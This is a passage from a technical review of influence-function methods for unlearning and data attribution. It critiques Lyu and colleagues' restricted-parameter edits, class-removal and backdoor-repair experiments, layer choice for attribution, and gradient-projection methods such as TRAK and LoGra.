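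The theorem also needs strong assumptions. Training must have reached a point where the gradient is zero. The original, edited and retrained models must all lie in one convex region where $f$ and the Hessian change at limited rates. The loss on the remaining data must also be strongly convex in that region, with curvature of at least $\mu_{\min}>0$ in every direction. Deep networks usually violate this last condition. Lyu and colleagues found negative eigenvalues in the Hessian of an MNIST network unless they regularized it strongly enough. The theorem can explain why avoiding flat directions might help, but it gives no guarantee for an edit to an ordinary network.

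### Whether the edit forgets

Theorem 2 is about the loss on the removed examples, which an edit should raise. Let $L_S$ be those examples' share of the training loss. Its gradient is $g$, and we write $H_S$ for its Hessian. If $L_S$ is locally convex and the update does not point against $g$, then the edit raises $L_S$ by at least

$$\Big(1-c+\frac{\sigma_{\min}(H_S)}{2\,\sigma_{\max}(H_J)^2}\Big)\,\|H_JH_J^{+}g\|^2$$

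for some $c$ between 0 and 1. The last factor is the squared length of the part of the removal gradient that $J$ can express, so Lyu and colleagues conclude that a good set should capture most of that gradient.

However, the theorem does not give the size of $c$. In the weakest case, $c=1$, the first term vanishes and the guarantee depends on $\sigma_{\min}(H_S)$, which is probably zero in a large network. A class of 6,000 MNIST images with ten outputs each gives a Gauss-Newton matrix of rank at most 60,000, while the MNIST network in these experiments has about two million weights. If $c=1$ and $\sigma_{\min}(H_S)=0$, the theorem guarantees only that the loss on the removed data does not fall, which already follows from its two assumptions.

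Lyu and colleagues state the inequality for the full update with $c=0$, which is false in general. For example, if a single parameter has curvature 10, the removal gradient is 1, and the removed data has negligible curvature, the update is 0.1 and raises the loss on the removed data by 0.1. Under the inequality, the increase should be at least 1. Their argument that a well-chosen subset can forget more than a full update has little support because it compares these two lower limits. Forgetting more also doesn't always bring the model closer to a retrained one, since an edit can raise the loss on the removed data further than retraining would.

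### The selectors

To choose $J$ in practice, Lyu and colleagues group the parameters into blocks. In their two simpler selectors, a block consists of the weights that produce one output channel of a layer. "Top gradients" runs the removed data through the network, measures the size of the loss gradient at each channel's output, and takes the highest-scoring blocks until they cover a chosen percentage of the layer. "Top outputs" uses the size of the activation instead, which requires no backward pass. The third selector, curvature-aware parameter selection (CAPS), scores a block $B$ by

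$$S(B)=g_B^{\top}(C_B+\lambda I)^{-1}g_B,$$

where $g_B$ is the block's part of the removal gradient, $C_B$ approximates its curvature and $\lambda$ is a small damping constant. As controls, they select parameters at random or reverse each score and take the lowest-ranked blocks.

The CAPS formula favors low curvature, although the paper says it penalizes it. For one parameter with gradient 1 and $\lambda=0.01$, a curvature of 1 gives a score of 0.99, a curvature of 0.1 gives 9.09, and a curvature of zero gives 100.

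An appendix derives the score from the generalized form but does not remove the contradiction. It starts from the exact reduction in the squared residual when only block $B$ may move,

$$(H_B^{\top}g)^{\top}(H_B^{\top}H_B)^{-1}(H_B^{\top}g),$$

and then substitutes $g_B$ for $H_B^{\top}g$ and $C_B+\lambda I$ for $H_B^{\top}H_B$. For an uncoupled parameter with curvature $\mu$, the exact expression is $(\mu g)^2/\mu^2=g^2$, which does not depend on curvature at all. The substitution drops $\mu$ from the numerator and keeps it in the denominator, which creates a preference for flat blocks. The appendix still describes the inverse-curvature term as suppressing them. It adds that the method discards numerically unstable blocks before ranking the rest, and this separate filter, for which it gives no threshold, is the only step that could exclude flat blocks.

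If there is no damping and $C_B$ is the block's own Hessian, the CAPS score is twice the amount by which the frozen form reduces the quadratic loss when it updates only that block. CAPS therefore suits the frozen form better than the generalized form it was built for.

### Does the theory predict which sets work?

Lyu and colleagues tested the selectors by removing a class from an MNIST network and measuring accuracy on the other classes. Each selector chose 10% of the parameters, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds. They also estimated $C_H$ from small random perturbations (about 130) and computed the two terms inside the bracket of Theorem 1.

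| Selector | Curvature term | Residual $\rho(J)$ | Sum | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 1.0948 | 0 | 1.0948 | 93.38% |
| CAPS | 1.0802 | 0.0048 | 1.0850 | 94.95% |
| Top outputs | 1.0814 | 0.0049 | 1.0863 | 94.97% |
| Top gradients | 1.0839 | 0.0049 | 1.0888 | 94.85% |
| Random | 1.2096 | 0.0047 | 1.2143 | 87.85% |
| Bottom outputs | 1.1498 | 0.0051 | 1.1548 | 57.18% |
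| Bottom gradients | 1.2516 | 0.0053 | 1.2569 | 60.83% |
| Reverse CAPS | 1.3167 | 0.0055 | 1.3222 | 57.10% |

The choice of parameters matters, since a bad 10% lowers accuracy by more than 30 points, but the theory explains only part of this difference. As Theorem 1 would suggest, the three good selectors have a lower sum than the full update and the other four have a higher one, but the good selectors' advantage is under 1%. The sum also doesn't rank the bad sets correctly, since random selection has a worse sum than bottom outputs yet retains 30 points more accuracy. Random selection also leaves the smallest residual of all seven restricted sets, so capturing the removal gradient does not separate good sets from bad ones here. Lyu and colleagues call the exercise a consistency check that does not verify the theorem's assumptions. The edits behind the accuracy column also used step lengths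 chosen by trial, whereas the theorem is about the update at its computed length.

A second diagnostic compares gradient capture, $\|H_JH_J^{+}g\|/\|g\|$, across datasets. The shortfall from retraining is in percentage points of retain accuracy.

| Dataset | Gradient capture | Residual as share of $\|g\|$ | Shortfall from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 66.45% | 74.73% | 3.14 |
| SVHN | 84.98% | 52.71% | 0.37 |
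| CIFAR-10 | 95.49% | 29.68% | −0.01 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 98.53% | 17.07% | 0.07 |
| PubMed 20k RCT | 99.42% | 10.73% | 0.44 |

The captured and uncaptured parts are at right angles, so the squares of their lengths add up to one, and a capture of 95% still leaves a residual of 30%. MNIST has both the lowest capture and the largest shortfall, which fits the theory. The other four datasets don't follow this pattern, since PubMed has the highest capture but the second-largest shortfall. Five datasets and four kinds of network provide weak evidence that capture matters.

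Lyu and colleagues also varied the percentage of editable parameters. At 5% and 10%, CAPS and top gradients stayed close to the retraining reference on all five datasets. Top outputs did best on 20 Newsgroups but was less stable elsewhere. Reverse CAPS and bottom gradits got worse as the percentage fell, and sometimes failed to remove the class at all. Lyu and colleagues write that bottom outputs avoided a severe loss of retained accuracy because channels with low activation can still have large gradients, but in the MNIST diagnostics it did as badly as reverse CAPS. They also report that selection gained 16.53 points over the full update on MNIST, but the gain in their main results is 1.57 points. The experiments support editing relevant parameters rather than irrelevant ones, but the exact size of the gain over updating all parameters is unreliable.

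### Choosing layers for attribution

For attribution, a subset of parameters is good enough if its gradients put the training examples in the right order. The last layer, the usual choice, is small and its gradient has a simple form. If it multiplies activations $a$ by a weight matrix, and $e$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, then the weight gradient is $ea^{\top}$. The dot product between the gradients of two examples is

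$$(e^{\top}e')(a^{\top}a'),$$

so without a curvature matrix the score is high when the model makes similar errors on two examples and represents them similarly just before its output.

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) argued in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* that late layers are a poor choice for language models. They used TracIn, which replaces the curvature matrix with the identity and adds up gradient dot products over checkpoints saved during training. They reasoned that many examples have large gradients in late layers but in opposing directions, so the weights hardly move even though each of these examples gets a large score. They measured this cancellation by dividing the summed lengths of the individual gradients, weighted by the learning rate, by the distance the weights moved.

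They first compared layers in a small convolutional network that sorts news stories into four topics. The cancellation ratio was 1,863 for the word embeddings (the first layer, which turns each word into a vector), 3,126 for the third layer and 2,966 for the last. They then removed the examples that were most helpful to a prediction according to each layer's scores, and retrained. The probability of the correct class fell by 0.077 on average with scores from the embeddings, 0.016 with scores from the last layer and 0.065 with scores from all layers. When they removed harmful examples instead, scores from all layers did as well as scores from the embeddings.

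The main test used BERT models. For 40 comments from a toxicity dataset, Yeh and colleagues removed between 10 and 100 of the 50,000 training examples and retrained ten times at each size. Removing the examples ranked most helpful lowered the correct-class probability by 0.100 with embedding scores and 0.013 with last-layer scores. Removing those ranked most harmful raised it by 0.149 and 0.023.

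Embedding gradients are nonzero only for words in the text, so these scores compare two texts through the words they share. Word overlap explains part of the advantage. A control that replaced the last layer's activation similarity with a standard word-overlap measure produced a fall of 0.067. But an embedding gradient passes back through every later layer, so it also depends on context. When Yeh and colleagues limited the candidates to the 5,000 training texts with the least overlap, embedding scores still beat last-layer scores (0.018 versus 0.006). The advantage disappeared when they excluded common tokens such as the markers that begin and end each input.

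*First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) tested the claim on larger models and more layers. Vitel and Chhabra took eight language-understanding tasks with up to 4,500 training examples each, flipped 20% of the labels, and fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters. They then removed the 30% of examples with the lowest influence scores, retrained, and measured test accuracy. They repeated each configuration with ten seeds. The table gives win rates for TracIn, meaning how often one group of layers beat another on the same task and seed.

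| Model | Word embeddings | Best quarter of the attention layers | Classification head |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.54 | 0.50 (first) | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.44 | 0.54 (first and second) | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.40 | 0.57 (second) | 0.22 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.50 | 0.61 (first) | 0.20 |

Both papers therefore find that the last layer works poorly when scores are added or averaged, but they disagree about the first layer. Embeddings worked best only on RoBERTa-Large, the smallest model. However, a variant by Yeh and colleagues that keeps the ten words with the largest gradients did better, reaching 0.56 on Llama and 0.58 on Mistral. On Llama, no choice of layer clearly beat removing examples at random, so ranking the layers for that model has little practical value.

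Vitel and Chhabra confirmed that embeddings have the least cancellation, but found almost no relation between a layer's cancellation and the accuracy after filtering, with correlations between −0.3 and 0.3. They also proved that a parameter with extreme cancellation can improve the scores. Suppose a mislabeled example has gradient $(1,5)$ and a clean one has gradient $(1,-5)$, so that their gradients cancel completely in the second parameter. For a validation example with gradient $(1,-1)$, the first parameter alone gives both examples a score of 1, while both parameters together give the mislabeled example −4 and the clean one 6.

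Even the last layer's poor results depend on how the scores are combined. Averaging lets a few very large scores dominate. Vitel and Chhabra instead tried a voting rule that, for each validation example at each layer, counts votes against the lowest-ranked training examples. With voting, TracIn on the classification head rose from rank 12 to rank 1 on Mistral, and from 10 to 2 on RoBERTa-Large.

The two studies also differed in their tasks and in how they trained their models. Yeh and colleagues removed a few examples to change one prediction, while Vitel and Chhabra removed nearly a third of the data to filter out wrong labels. In their main test, Yeh and colleagues trained the embeddings of their BERT models, but Vitel and Chhabra froze the embeddings and so computed gradients for weights that training never changed. Yeh and colleagues had limited their claim to classification models trained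 end to end, and warned that it might not hold for models that generate text.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) also restrict the calculation to fewer parameters. LoRA fine-tuning keeps each original weight matrix fixed and adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, training only those two. Repeating the fine-tuning would change only the adapters, so using only their gradients leaves out no parameter that would change, just as when Guo and colleagues froze layers. Vitel and Chhabra compared adapters on the query and value matrices of the attention layers, and they found the most flipped labels using the $B$ matrices of the value adapters. The best of these matrices were in the middle layers of the larger models and the later layers of the smaller ones.

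Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the weights of the MLP layers, the fully connected layers that alternate with attention. This leaves out any influence through changes to the attention weights. They found that influence was spread fairly evenly across the layers, but that influential training texts tended to have a more abstract relation to the query in the middle layers and to share its wording in the first and last layers.

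Work on selecting training data also points to the middle layers. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, looked for a layer whose gradients are large but change little when an example is reworded or reformatted. Their rule always chose a middle layer, between 12 and 16 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B and between 18 and 23 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. On LLaMA, the sets selected using that layer's gradients overlapped by 56% across rewordings, compared with 48% and 49% for two methods that use all layers. This gain is partly a result of the rule itself, which favors stable gradients. But models trained on the selected 5% of the data also scored slightly higher on average than models trained on data selected by either all-layer method. Averaging over the three or five best layers added at most 0.22 points. Gu and colleagues measured how useful the selected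 data were for training, which does not establish that the scores predict the effect of removing an example.

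## Class removal and backdoor repair with the restricted forms

The quadratic examples show that the frozen, projected and generalized forms can give different results, but not which form edits a real network best. Lyu and colleagues tested this mainly by class removal. They trained a classifier, estimated how its parameters would change if every training example of one class were missing, added that change to the network, and compared the result with a network retrained without the class.

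The two main measures are retain accuracy and unlearn accuracy. Retain accuracy is the accuracy on test examples from the other classes and should stay high. Unlearn accuracy is the accuracy on the removed class and should fall to zero. The target for both is the value reached by a reference network retrained without the removed class. This network still has an output for that class, but training only ever pushes the output down, so the network almost never predicts that class.

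### Removing ships from CIFAR-10

The 2024 version of the paper has the only class-removal experiment that compares all three restricted forms. Lyu and colleagues used VGG-11, a convolutional image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each with 5,000 training images. They removed class 8, the ships, while changing 5%, 15% or 30% of the parameters. They also ran two estimators that change every parameter, the original and a second-order one by Basu and colleagues that adds a correction for large removals.

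| Update | Parameters changed | Retain accuracy (%) | Unlearn accuracy (%) | Loss on removed class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.07 | 93.80 | 0.27 |
| Generalized | 5% | 90.13 ± 1.60 | 0.26 ± 0.65 | 5.31 ± 1.24 |
| Frozen | 5% | 89.24 ± 2.11 | 0.41 ± 0.80 | 5.93 ± 1.49 |
| Projected | 5% | 87.95 ± 2.65 | 0.72 ± 0.77 | 7.49 ± 0.96 |
| Generalized | 15% | 89.31 ± 1.73 | 0.56 ± 0.82 | 6.70 ± 1.27 |
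| Frozen | 15% | 88.78 ± 2.10 | 0.45 ± 0.91 | 6.99 ± 1.68 |
| Projected | 15% | 87.27 ± 1.84 | 1.41 ± 1.48 | 7.99 ± 0.80 |
| Generalized | 30% | 87.93 ± 1.50 | 0.76 ± 0.87 | 8.04 ± 0.88 |
| Frozen | 30% | 88.42 ± 1.89 | 0.63 ± 0.80 | 7.67 ± 1.28 |
| Projected | 30% | 86.89 ± 1.95 | 1.31 ± 0.98 | 8.16 ± 0.90 |
| Original | 100% | 86.06 ± 2.17 | 1.29 ± 0.68 | 8.66 ± 1.05 |
| Second-order | 100% | 84.34 ± 1.90 | 2.63 ± 1.20 | 7.97 ± 0.59 |
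| Retrained | 100% | 91.79 | 0.00 | 8.66 |

The generalized form's retain accuracy is 0.89 points higher than the frozen form's at 5%, 0.53 points higher at 15%, and 0.49 points lower at 30%. All three gaps are smaller than the spread of either method. Averaging many runs can reveal a real difference smaller than the spread, but these gaps are probably noise. If the spreads are standard deviations and each row averages 20 runs, the number in the revised paper, the 0.89-point gap is only about 1.5 standard errors. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to prefer the generalized form to the frozen one.

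The projected form does worse than both at every size. Its gap to the generalized form exceeds the spreads of both forms only at 15%, where it is 2.04 points. At 5% the gap is 2.18 points, which exceeds the generalized form's spread but not the projected form's. Under the same assumption of 20 runs, the 5% gap would be about three standard errors. Based on the earlier derivation, the likely reason is that the projected form keeps movements along flat directions but discards the movements that offset them.

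The clearest result is that restricting the edit helps. The frozen form beats the original estimator by more than either spread at all three sizes, and the generalized form does so at 5% and 15%. Every restricted form loses retain accuracy as the editable share grows, but the frozen form loses only 0.82 points between 5% and 30%, compared with 2.20 for the generalized form.

Part of any difference between the frozen and generalized rows may also come from the curvature matrix. The frozen baseline in this version computes curvature on the full data, while the generalized form leaves out the removed class. Because that class is a tenth of the data, leaving it out of the curvature could change the direction of the update as well as its length.

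The last column reverses the order of the methods. Lyu and colleagues mark a higher loss on the removed class as better, but the retrained network's value is 8.66, and the original estimator's average matches it exactly. The generalized form at 5% is the furthest from it of all the edits. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an average of 5.31 means the network gives the correct label "ship" a typical probability of about 0.5%, while 8.66 means about 0.02%. Both networks almost never predict "ship", so unlearn accuracy does not show the nearly thirtyfold difference in probability.

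### Repairing a backdoor

Lyu and colleagues worried that a class-removal result could be faked. Adding a large negative bias to a class's output can stop a classifier from predicting that class without changing the rest of the network. They therefore added an experiment on backdoors, which are hidden rules that an attacker plants through the training data.

They stamped a check pattern on 30% of the MNIST images and changed those images' labels to one target digit. A network with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer learned to classify ordinary digits correctly and to output the target digit for images with the pattern. They trained the reference network on the same stamped images with their true labels, so the repair corrects labels rather than deleting images.

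The test uses three measures. Accuracy should stay high on ordinary test images and on stamped images scored against their true labels. The rate at which the network gives stamped images the attacker's label should fall to about 9.4%, the share of those images that really show the target digit. The restricted forms changed 5% of the parameters, the proportion that worked best for them.

| Network | Ordinary images (%) | Stamped images, true label (%) | Stamped images, attacker's label (%) |
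|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 99.61 | 9.42 | 100.00 |
| Generalized | 98.26 ± 0.66 | 95.38 ± 0.36 | 11.48 ± 0.48 |
| Frozen | 91.05 ± 4.50 | 88.76 ± 5.44 | 16.15 ± 6.78 |
| Projected | 95.78 ± 0.25 | 92.30 ± 0.97 | 11.77 ± 0.81 |
| Original | 97.84 ± 0.00 | 93.25 ± 0.00 | 14.22 ± 0.00 |
| Second-order | 98.23 ± 0.01 | 86.30 ± 0.02 | 21.75 ± 0.02 |
| Retrained | 99.96 | 99.98 | 9.40 |

The backdoor experiment is better evidence for the generalized form than the ship experiment. The generalized form beats both the frozen and the projected form on ordinary images and on true labels, by more than either method's spread. On the attacker's label, it is within the spread of both but beats the original estimator by 2.74 points. The bias trick can't explain the result, because suppressing the target digit's output would also make the network misclassify every ordinary image of that digit, limiting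 accuracy on ordinary images to about 90%.

The frozen form was about level with the generalized form on CIFAR-10, but here it is the worst method on ordinary images and has by far the widest spreads. The ranking of the restricted forms therefore depends on the task. Restriction alone doesn't guarantee a better edit, since the original estimator beats the frozen form on all three averages in the table and the projected form on two of them.

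No edit comes close to the retrained reference network on stamped images. The generalized form still misclassifies 4.62% of them, compared with 0.02% for the reference. Some of the reference figures are also uncertain, because the paper reports different test accuracies in two places. Its appendix gives 98.96% for the backdoored network and 98.98% for the reference, while its results table gives 99.61% and 99.96%.

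### Five image and text benchmarks

In the revised paper, Lyu and colleagues repeated class removal on five datasets and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They added SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 20 Newsgroups (forum posts sorted by topic) and PubMed 20k RCT (sentences from medical abstracts, sorted by their role). The generalized form changed 10% of the parameters.

| Dataset | Network | Retain accuracy, retrained (%) | Retain accuracy, generalized (%) |
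|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected, eight layers | 98.09 | 94.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 85.86 | 85.87 |
| SVHN | VGG-11 | 95.51 | 95.14 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Two-layer BERT | 65.52 | 65.45 |
| PubMed 20k RCT | Two-layer BERT | 87.64 | 87.20 |

The edited network performs similarly to the retrained network on every dataset except MNIST, where it makes 2.6 times as many errors on the remaining digits.

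The competitors included the original, frozen and second-order estimators, DataInf and EK-FAC (which approximate the curvature matrix with less computation), and the Arnoldi method of Schioppa and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues report that the generalized form beat these influence-function baselines by at most 2.12 points of retain accuracy and 2.73 points of unlearning performance. On PubMed, however, Diff-In, a method that uses information from the course of training, had the best unlearn accuracy, at 1.41% against 1.61% for the generalized form. On SVHN the generalized form tied for the best unlearn accuracy, at 0.00%.

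The frozen form's results on CIFAR-10 varied widely between seeds, so its average there is a poor guide to what a single edit would do. One possible cause is that the block it inverts, $H_{JJ}$, can have eigenvalues that are negative or close to zero, in which case small sampling errors change the solution a great deal. The revised comparison omits the simple projected form, and the Arnoldi method is not a substitute for it. The 2024 experiments remain the only direct comparison of the three restricted forms.

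The spreads in these benchmarks also leave out how much retrained networks differ when their initial weights and the order of the data change. Lyu and colleagues edited one trained network per dataset, so the spread across seeds measures only how much an edit varies when its starting network stays the same. Every retraining row has a spread of ±0.00. It is therefore hard to tell whether a shortfall of 0.07 or 0.44 points is larger than the ordinary difference between two retrainings.

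The networks are also small by current standards, and all are classifiers. Lyu and colleagues consider generative models an unsolved case because of the computation required and because it is unclear how to judge the edit.

### A tuned step along a fixed direction

None of the class-removal results test the size of the change that the formulas predict, because the edits in both versions of the paper use only the direction of each update. If $d$ is the update computed at the trained parameters and $\gamma$ is the step length, the parameters after $t$ steps are

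$$\hat\theta+t\gamma\,\frac{d}{\|d\|}.$$

Lyu and colleagues take the direction of this line from the influence function, search for the best distance along it, and report the network with the best score.

They had reason to do this, because Rubinstein and Hopkins found that the original estimator tends to understate the effect of a removal. However, the search hides any error in length. In the earlier example of the mean, the original estimator gave −0.75 instead of −1, and a search along its direction would have found the exact answer.

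Retraining averages the loss over the remaining examples only, so in the revised paper Lyu and colleagues multiply the average loss on the removed class by the ratio of removed to remaining examples, which is 1/9 for one of ten equal classes. This correction changes only the length of $d$, so the rescaling also cancels it, and it has no effect on the edited networks.

In 2024 the step length was 0.03, and the edit continued until it reached the best F1 score. The reported scores match the harmonic mean of retain accuracy $a$ and the error rate on the removed class, $1-u$, where $u$ is the unlearn accuracy:

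$$F_1=\frac{2a(1-u)}{a+(1-u)}.$$

For the generalized form at 5%, $a=0.9013$ and $u=0.0026$ give a score of 0.947, while the retrained network scores 0.957. Computing the score does not require a retrained network, so an editor could use the same search, provided they choose the step and report the accuracy on different examples. But the score is high whenever a network classifies the other classes well and avoids the removed one. It does not measure how close the edited network is to the retrained one, so an edit could in principle score higher than the retrained network.

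The stopping rule may matter a lot. In another 2024 experiment on the same kind of network, Lyu and colleagues removed class 0, the airplanes, with steps of 0.06, and stopped once unlearn accuracy fell below 0.4%. The original estimator's test accuracy was then 76.13%, ten points lower than its retain accuracy in the ship experiment. The class, step length and stopping rule all differed between the two experiments, so their effects can't be separated. The gap is still much larger than the differences between the restricted forms.

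Appendix J of the revised paper describes a similar search but doesn't specify the step length, the formula for the score, or the data on which the score was computed. If the score was computed on the same test examples as the reported accuracies, picking the best candidate would make every method look better than it is, and the bias would be largest for methods whose results fluctuate most from step to step.

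The search also differed between methods, because only the generalized form had to meet an extra limit on its accuracy on the removed class. This limit may have lowered its retain accuracy by excluding candidates that the other methods could use. But it also pushed the generalized form towards lower unlearn accuracy, so its advantage on that measure is partly due to the limit. A fairer test would bring every method to the same unlearn accuracy and then compare their retain accuracy.

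Moving the parameters in a straight line is also restrictive for a large edit. The best direction at the start may be a poor one by the end because the curvature changes as the parameters move, which Lyu and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. An estimator could do worse in this comparison because its direction becomes outdated sooner, even if its initial estimate was just as good.

### What low accuracy on a class leaves open

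The bias trick weakens the ship experiment more than Lyu and colleagues acknowledge. Lowering the original network's "ship" output until it is never the highest reduces unlearn accuracy to zero. Images of other classes that the network classified correctly keep their labels, because only the "ship" output fell. Some images that the network had mistaken for ships may now get the right label. Retain accuracy is therefore at least 91.07%, the value before any edit.

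This crude edit beats the average of every influence-function edit in the table on both measures, and its F1 score is at least 0.953, compared with 0.947 for the best of them. Yet it removes nothing the network learned about ships. The features that detect a hull or open water are still there, and restoring the bias brings back the original classifier. Class-removal accuracy can therefore help identify a bad edit, but a good score doesn't show that the edited network resembles a retrained one.

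Two networks with equal retain accuracy can still disagree on many images. On CIFAR-10, the generalized and retrained networks in the revised paper each misclassify about 14% of the remaining images. They could disagree on up to about 28% of these images if they made their errors on different ones.

The target of zero accuracy is also suitable only for removing whole classes. If an editor removed 50 of the 5,000 ships, a network retrained on the other 4,950 would still recognize most of the missing 50. An editor who searched for the best F1 score would push accuracy on those 50 toward zero, which would make the network less like the retrained one.

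For closer evidence, Lyu and colleagues compared how often different networks predicted each label for images of the removed class. The networks were a VGG-11 before the edit, versions with generalized edits to 5%, 15% and 30% of the parameters, and a retrained network. The edited networks' predictions were distributed over the other labels in a pattern similar to the retrained network's. This rules out some poor edits, such as one that labels every ship as a single arbitrary class. But the bias trick would give each ship the network's second-ranked label, and those labels might well follow the same pattern. The counts are also only totals, so two networks can have the same counts while labeling individual images differently.

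Lyu and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction, to the fifth and sixth convolutional layers. For images of the removed class, the edited networks' heatmaps looked like the retrained network's, not the original's. This is better evidence of an internal change than the histograms. But for images of the remaining classes, the edited networks' heatmaps looked more like the original's than the retrained network's, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to the parameters that the edit did not change.

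The heatmaps cover a few example images, compared by eye. Neither the heatmaps nor the histograms include the frozen or projected form, so an editor can't use them to choose among the three forms. A more demanding test would train a small classifier on each network's internal features and measure how many examples it needs to recognize ships. If the edit really removed the class, the classifier should need about as many examples with the edited network as with the retrained one.

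### Editing a class and ranking its members

A successful class edit also provides little evidence that the same estimator can rank individual training examples. Suppose the removed class has $N$ examples. Write the gradient of each one as $c+e_i$, where $c$ is the class average and $e_i$ is that example's deviation from it. The deviations add up to zero, so the removal gradient is

$$g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c+e_i)=\frac{N}{n}\,c.$$

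The edit depends only on $c$. An example's attribution score for a query $f$ is

$$\frac1n\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}c+\frac1n\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}e_i,$$

and the first term is the same for every member of the class. The order within the class therefore depends entirely on the deviations, which have cancelled out of the edit.

For example, suppose two training examples have gradients $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$, and the curvature matrix is the identity. The gradients sum to $(2,0)$. For a query with gradient $(1,1)$, the examples' scores are proportional to 3 and −1, so one example helps and the other hurts. An estimator that ignored the second coordinate would produce the same edit for removing both examples but give them equal scores.

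Ranking examples from different classes uses the class averages, but this is the easier part of attribution. Even the plain gradient scores that Koh and Liang tried separated training images by label, though they did not show which images with the right label were harmful.

For the same reason, the class-removal benchmarks are limited evidence about the methods that lose on them. Many of these methods were designed to score individual examples, and they may rank examples well even if they edit classes poorly. Lyu and colleagues make a similar distinction for methods that follow examples through training. They write that summing these per-example influences does not generally give their class-level edit, and that neither approach replaces the other.

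## Compressing gradients by random and spectral projection

Ranking a training set requires a separate gradient for every example, whereas removing a class requires only one. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each gradient takes up 16 gigabytes at half precision, so storing them for a million examples would take 16 petabytes. Recomputing them for each batch of queries avoids this storage but takes about as much computation as a training pass over the data. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn et al., 2024) estimates that EK-FAC, which recomputes the gradients, would need 11,300 GPU hours to score a billion tokens of text for 256 queries to Llama 3 8B. That would cost about $45,000 at the paper's quoted price of $4 an hour.

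Gradient projection compresses each gradient into a much shorter vector, which software can store once and reuse for every later query. Every weight can contribute to every number in that vector, and the method uses these vectors to compute a list of scores. Choosing a set $J$ of editable parameters serves a different purpose, since it limits which weights will change to produce a new model.

### Random projection step by step

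Let $g_i$ be the loss gradient of training example $i$, and let $P$ be a $k \times p$ matrix, where $p$ is the number of parameters and $k$ is far smaller. The entries of $P$ are random, with mean zero and variance $1/k$.

1. Compute the sketch $Pg_i$ of every training gradient and store it.
2. Average the products $(Pg_i)(Pg_i)^{\top}$ over the training set. The result is the $k\times k$ matrix $PFP^{\top}$, where $F=\frac1n\sum_i g_ig_i^{\top}$ is a common substitute for the Hessian.
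3. Add damping $\lambda$ and invert this small matrix.
4. Sketch the query's gradient $\nabla f$ and score each training example by

$$(P\nabla f)^{\top}(PFP^{\top}+\lambda I)^{-1}(Pg_i).$$

This leaves out the constant factor $1/n$, which doesn't affect the ranking. The usual justification for random projection is that it roughly preserves inner products and distances. The expected value of $P^{\top}P$ is the identity, so inner products between sketches are correct in expectation. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a sketch size proportional to $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to keep all distances between $n$ gradients within a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$, with high probability.

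Without damping, the score is exactly the change in $f$ from minimizing the quadratic loss when the parameters may move only in the directions given by the rows of $P$. The score is therefore the frozen form for a random subspace, and it reduces to the ordinary frozen form when each row of $P$ selects a single parameter.

With 8 billion parameters and a sketch size of about 4,000, the projection matrix $P$ would take up 128 terabytes, and multiplying a gradient by it would take longer than computing the gradient.

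### TRAK

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) replaces the network with a simpler model and then applies random projection. For a two-class network, it approximates the raw output, before conversion to a probability, by a linear function of the parameters around their trained values. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of that output. Statisticians have long had a good formula, based on a Newton step, for the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression.

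Let $\phi_i$ be the projected output gradient of example $i$, let $\Phi$ be the matrix with these vectors as its rows, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The score for a query $z$ is

$$\phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i).$$

TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) is named after the kernel formed by the inner products of the vectors $\phi_i$, a table of similarities between examples. The factor $1-p_i$ is the size of the loss's derivative with respect to the output, so $\phi_i(1-p_i)$ is the projected loss gradient up to its sign. TRAK therefore differs from the general recipe mainly in its curvature matrix, which weights all examples equally instead of giving more weight to those the model gets wrong. Park and colleagues also dropped two other terms from the classical formula because these barely changed the estimates.

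TRAK also averages over several models, because two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points can disagree, and no training example explains that disagreement. Park and colleagues train each network on a random subset of the data, average the $(1-p_i)$ factors and the rest of the formula separately, and multiply the two averages. An optional last step sets small scores to zero, which helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on the two-class tasks.

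Park and colleagues measured TRAK's accuracy by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data. With sketch sizes from 4,000 to 20,000, TRAK came close to the accuracy of datamodels, which are regressions fitted to the outputs of thousands of retrained networks, with less than a hundredth of the computation. TRAK scores from 100 networks did about as well as datamodels from 50,000 at estimating how many training images must be removed to flip a CIFAR-10 prediction. Training a large language model even 100 times is impractical, but they found that partly trained networks, or several checkpoints from one run, could replace separate models with little loss of accuracy.

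### Projecting each layer from both sides

LoGra, the method of Choe and colleagues, avoids both the huge projection matrix and the full gradient. For a text of $T$ tokens, a layer's weight gradient $ea^{\top}$ becomes the sum $\sum_t e_ta_t^{\top}$, with one vector of activations $a_t$ and one output gradient $e_t$ per token. Multiplying by a small random matrix on each side gives

$$P_{\text{out}}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_ta_t^{\top}\Big)P_{\text{in}}^{\top}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(P_{\text{out}}e_t)(P_{\text{in}}a_t)^{\top}.$$

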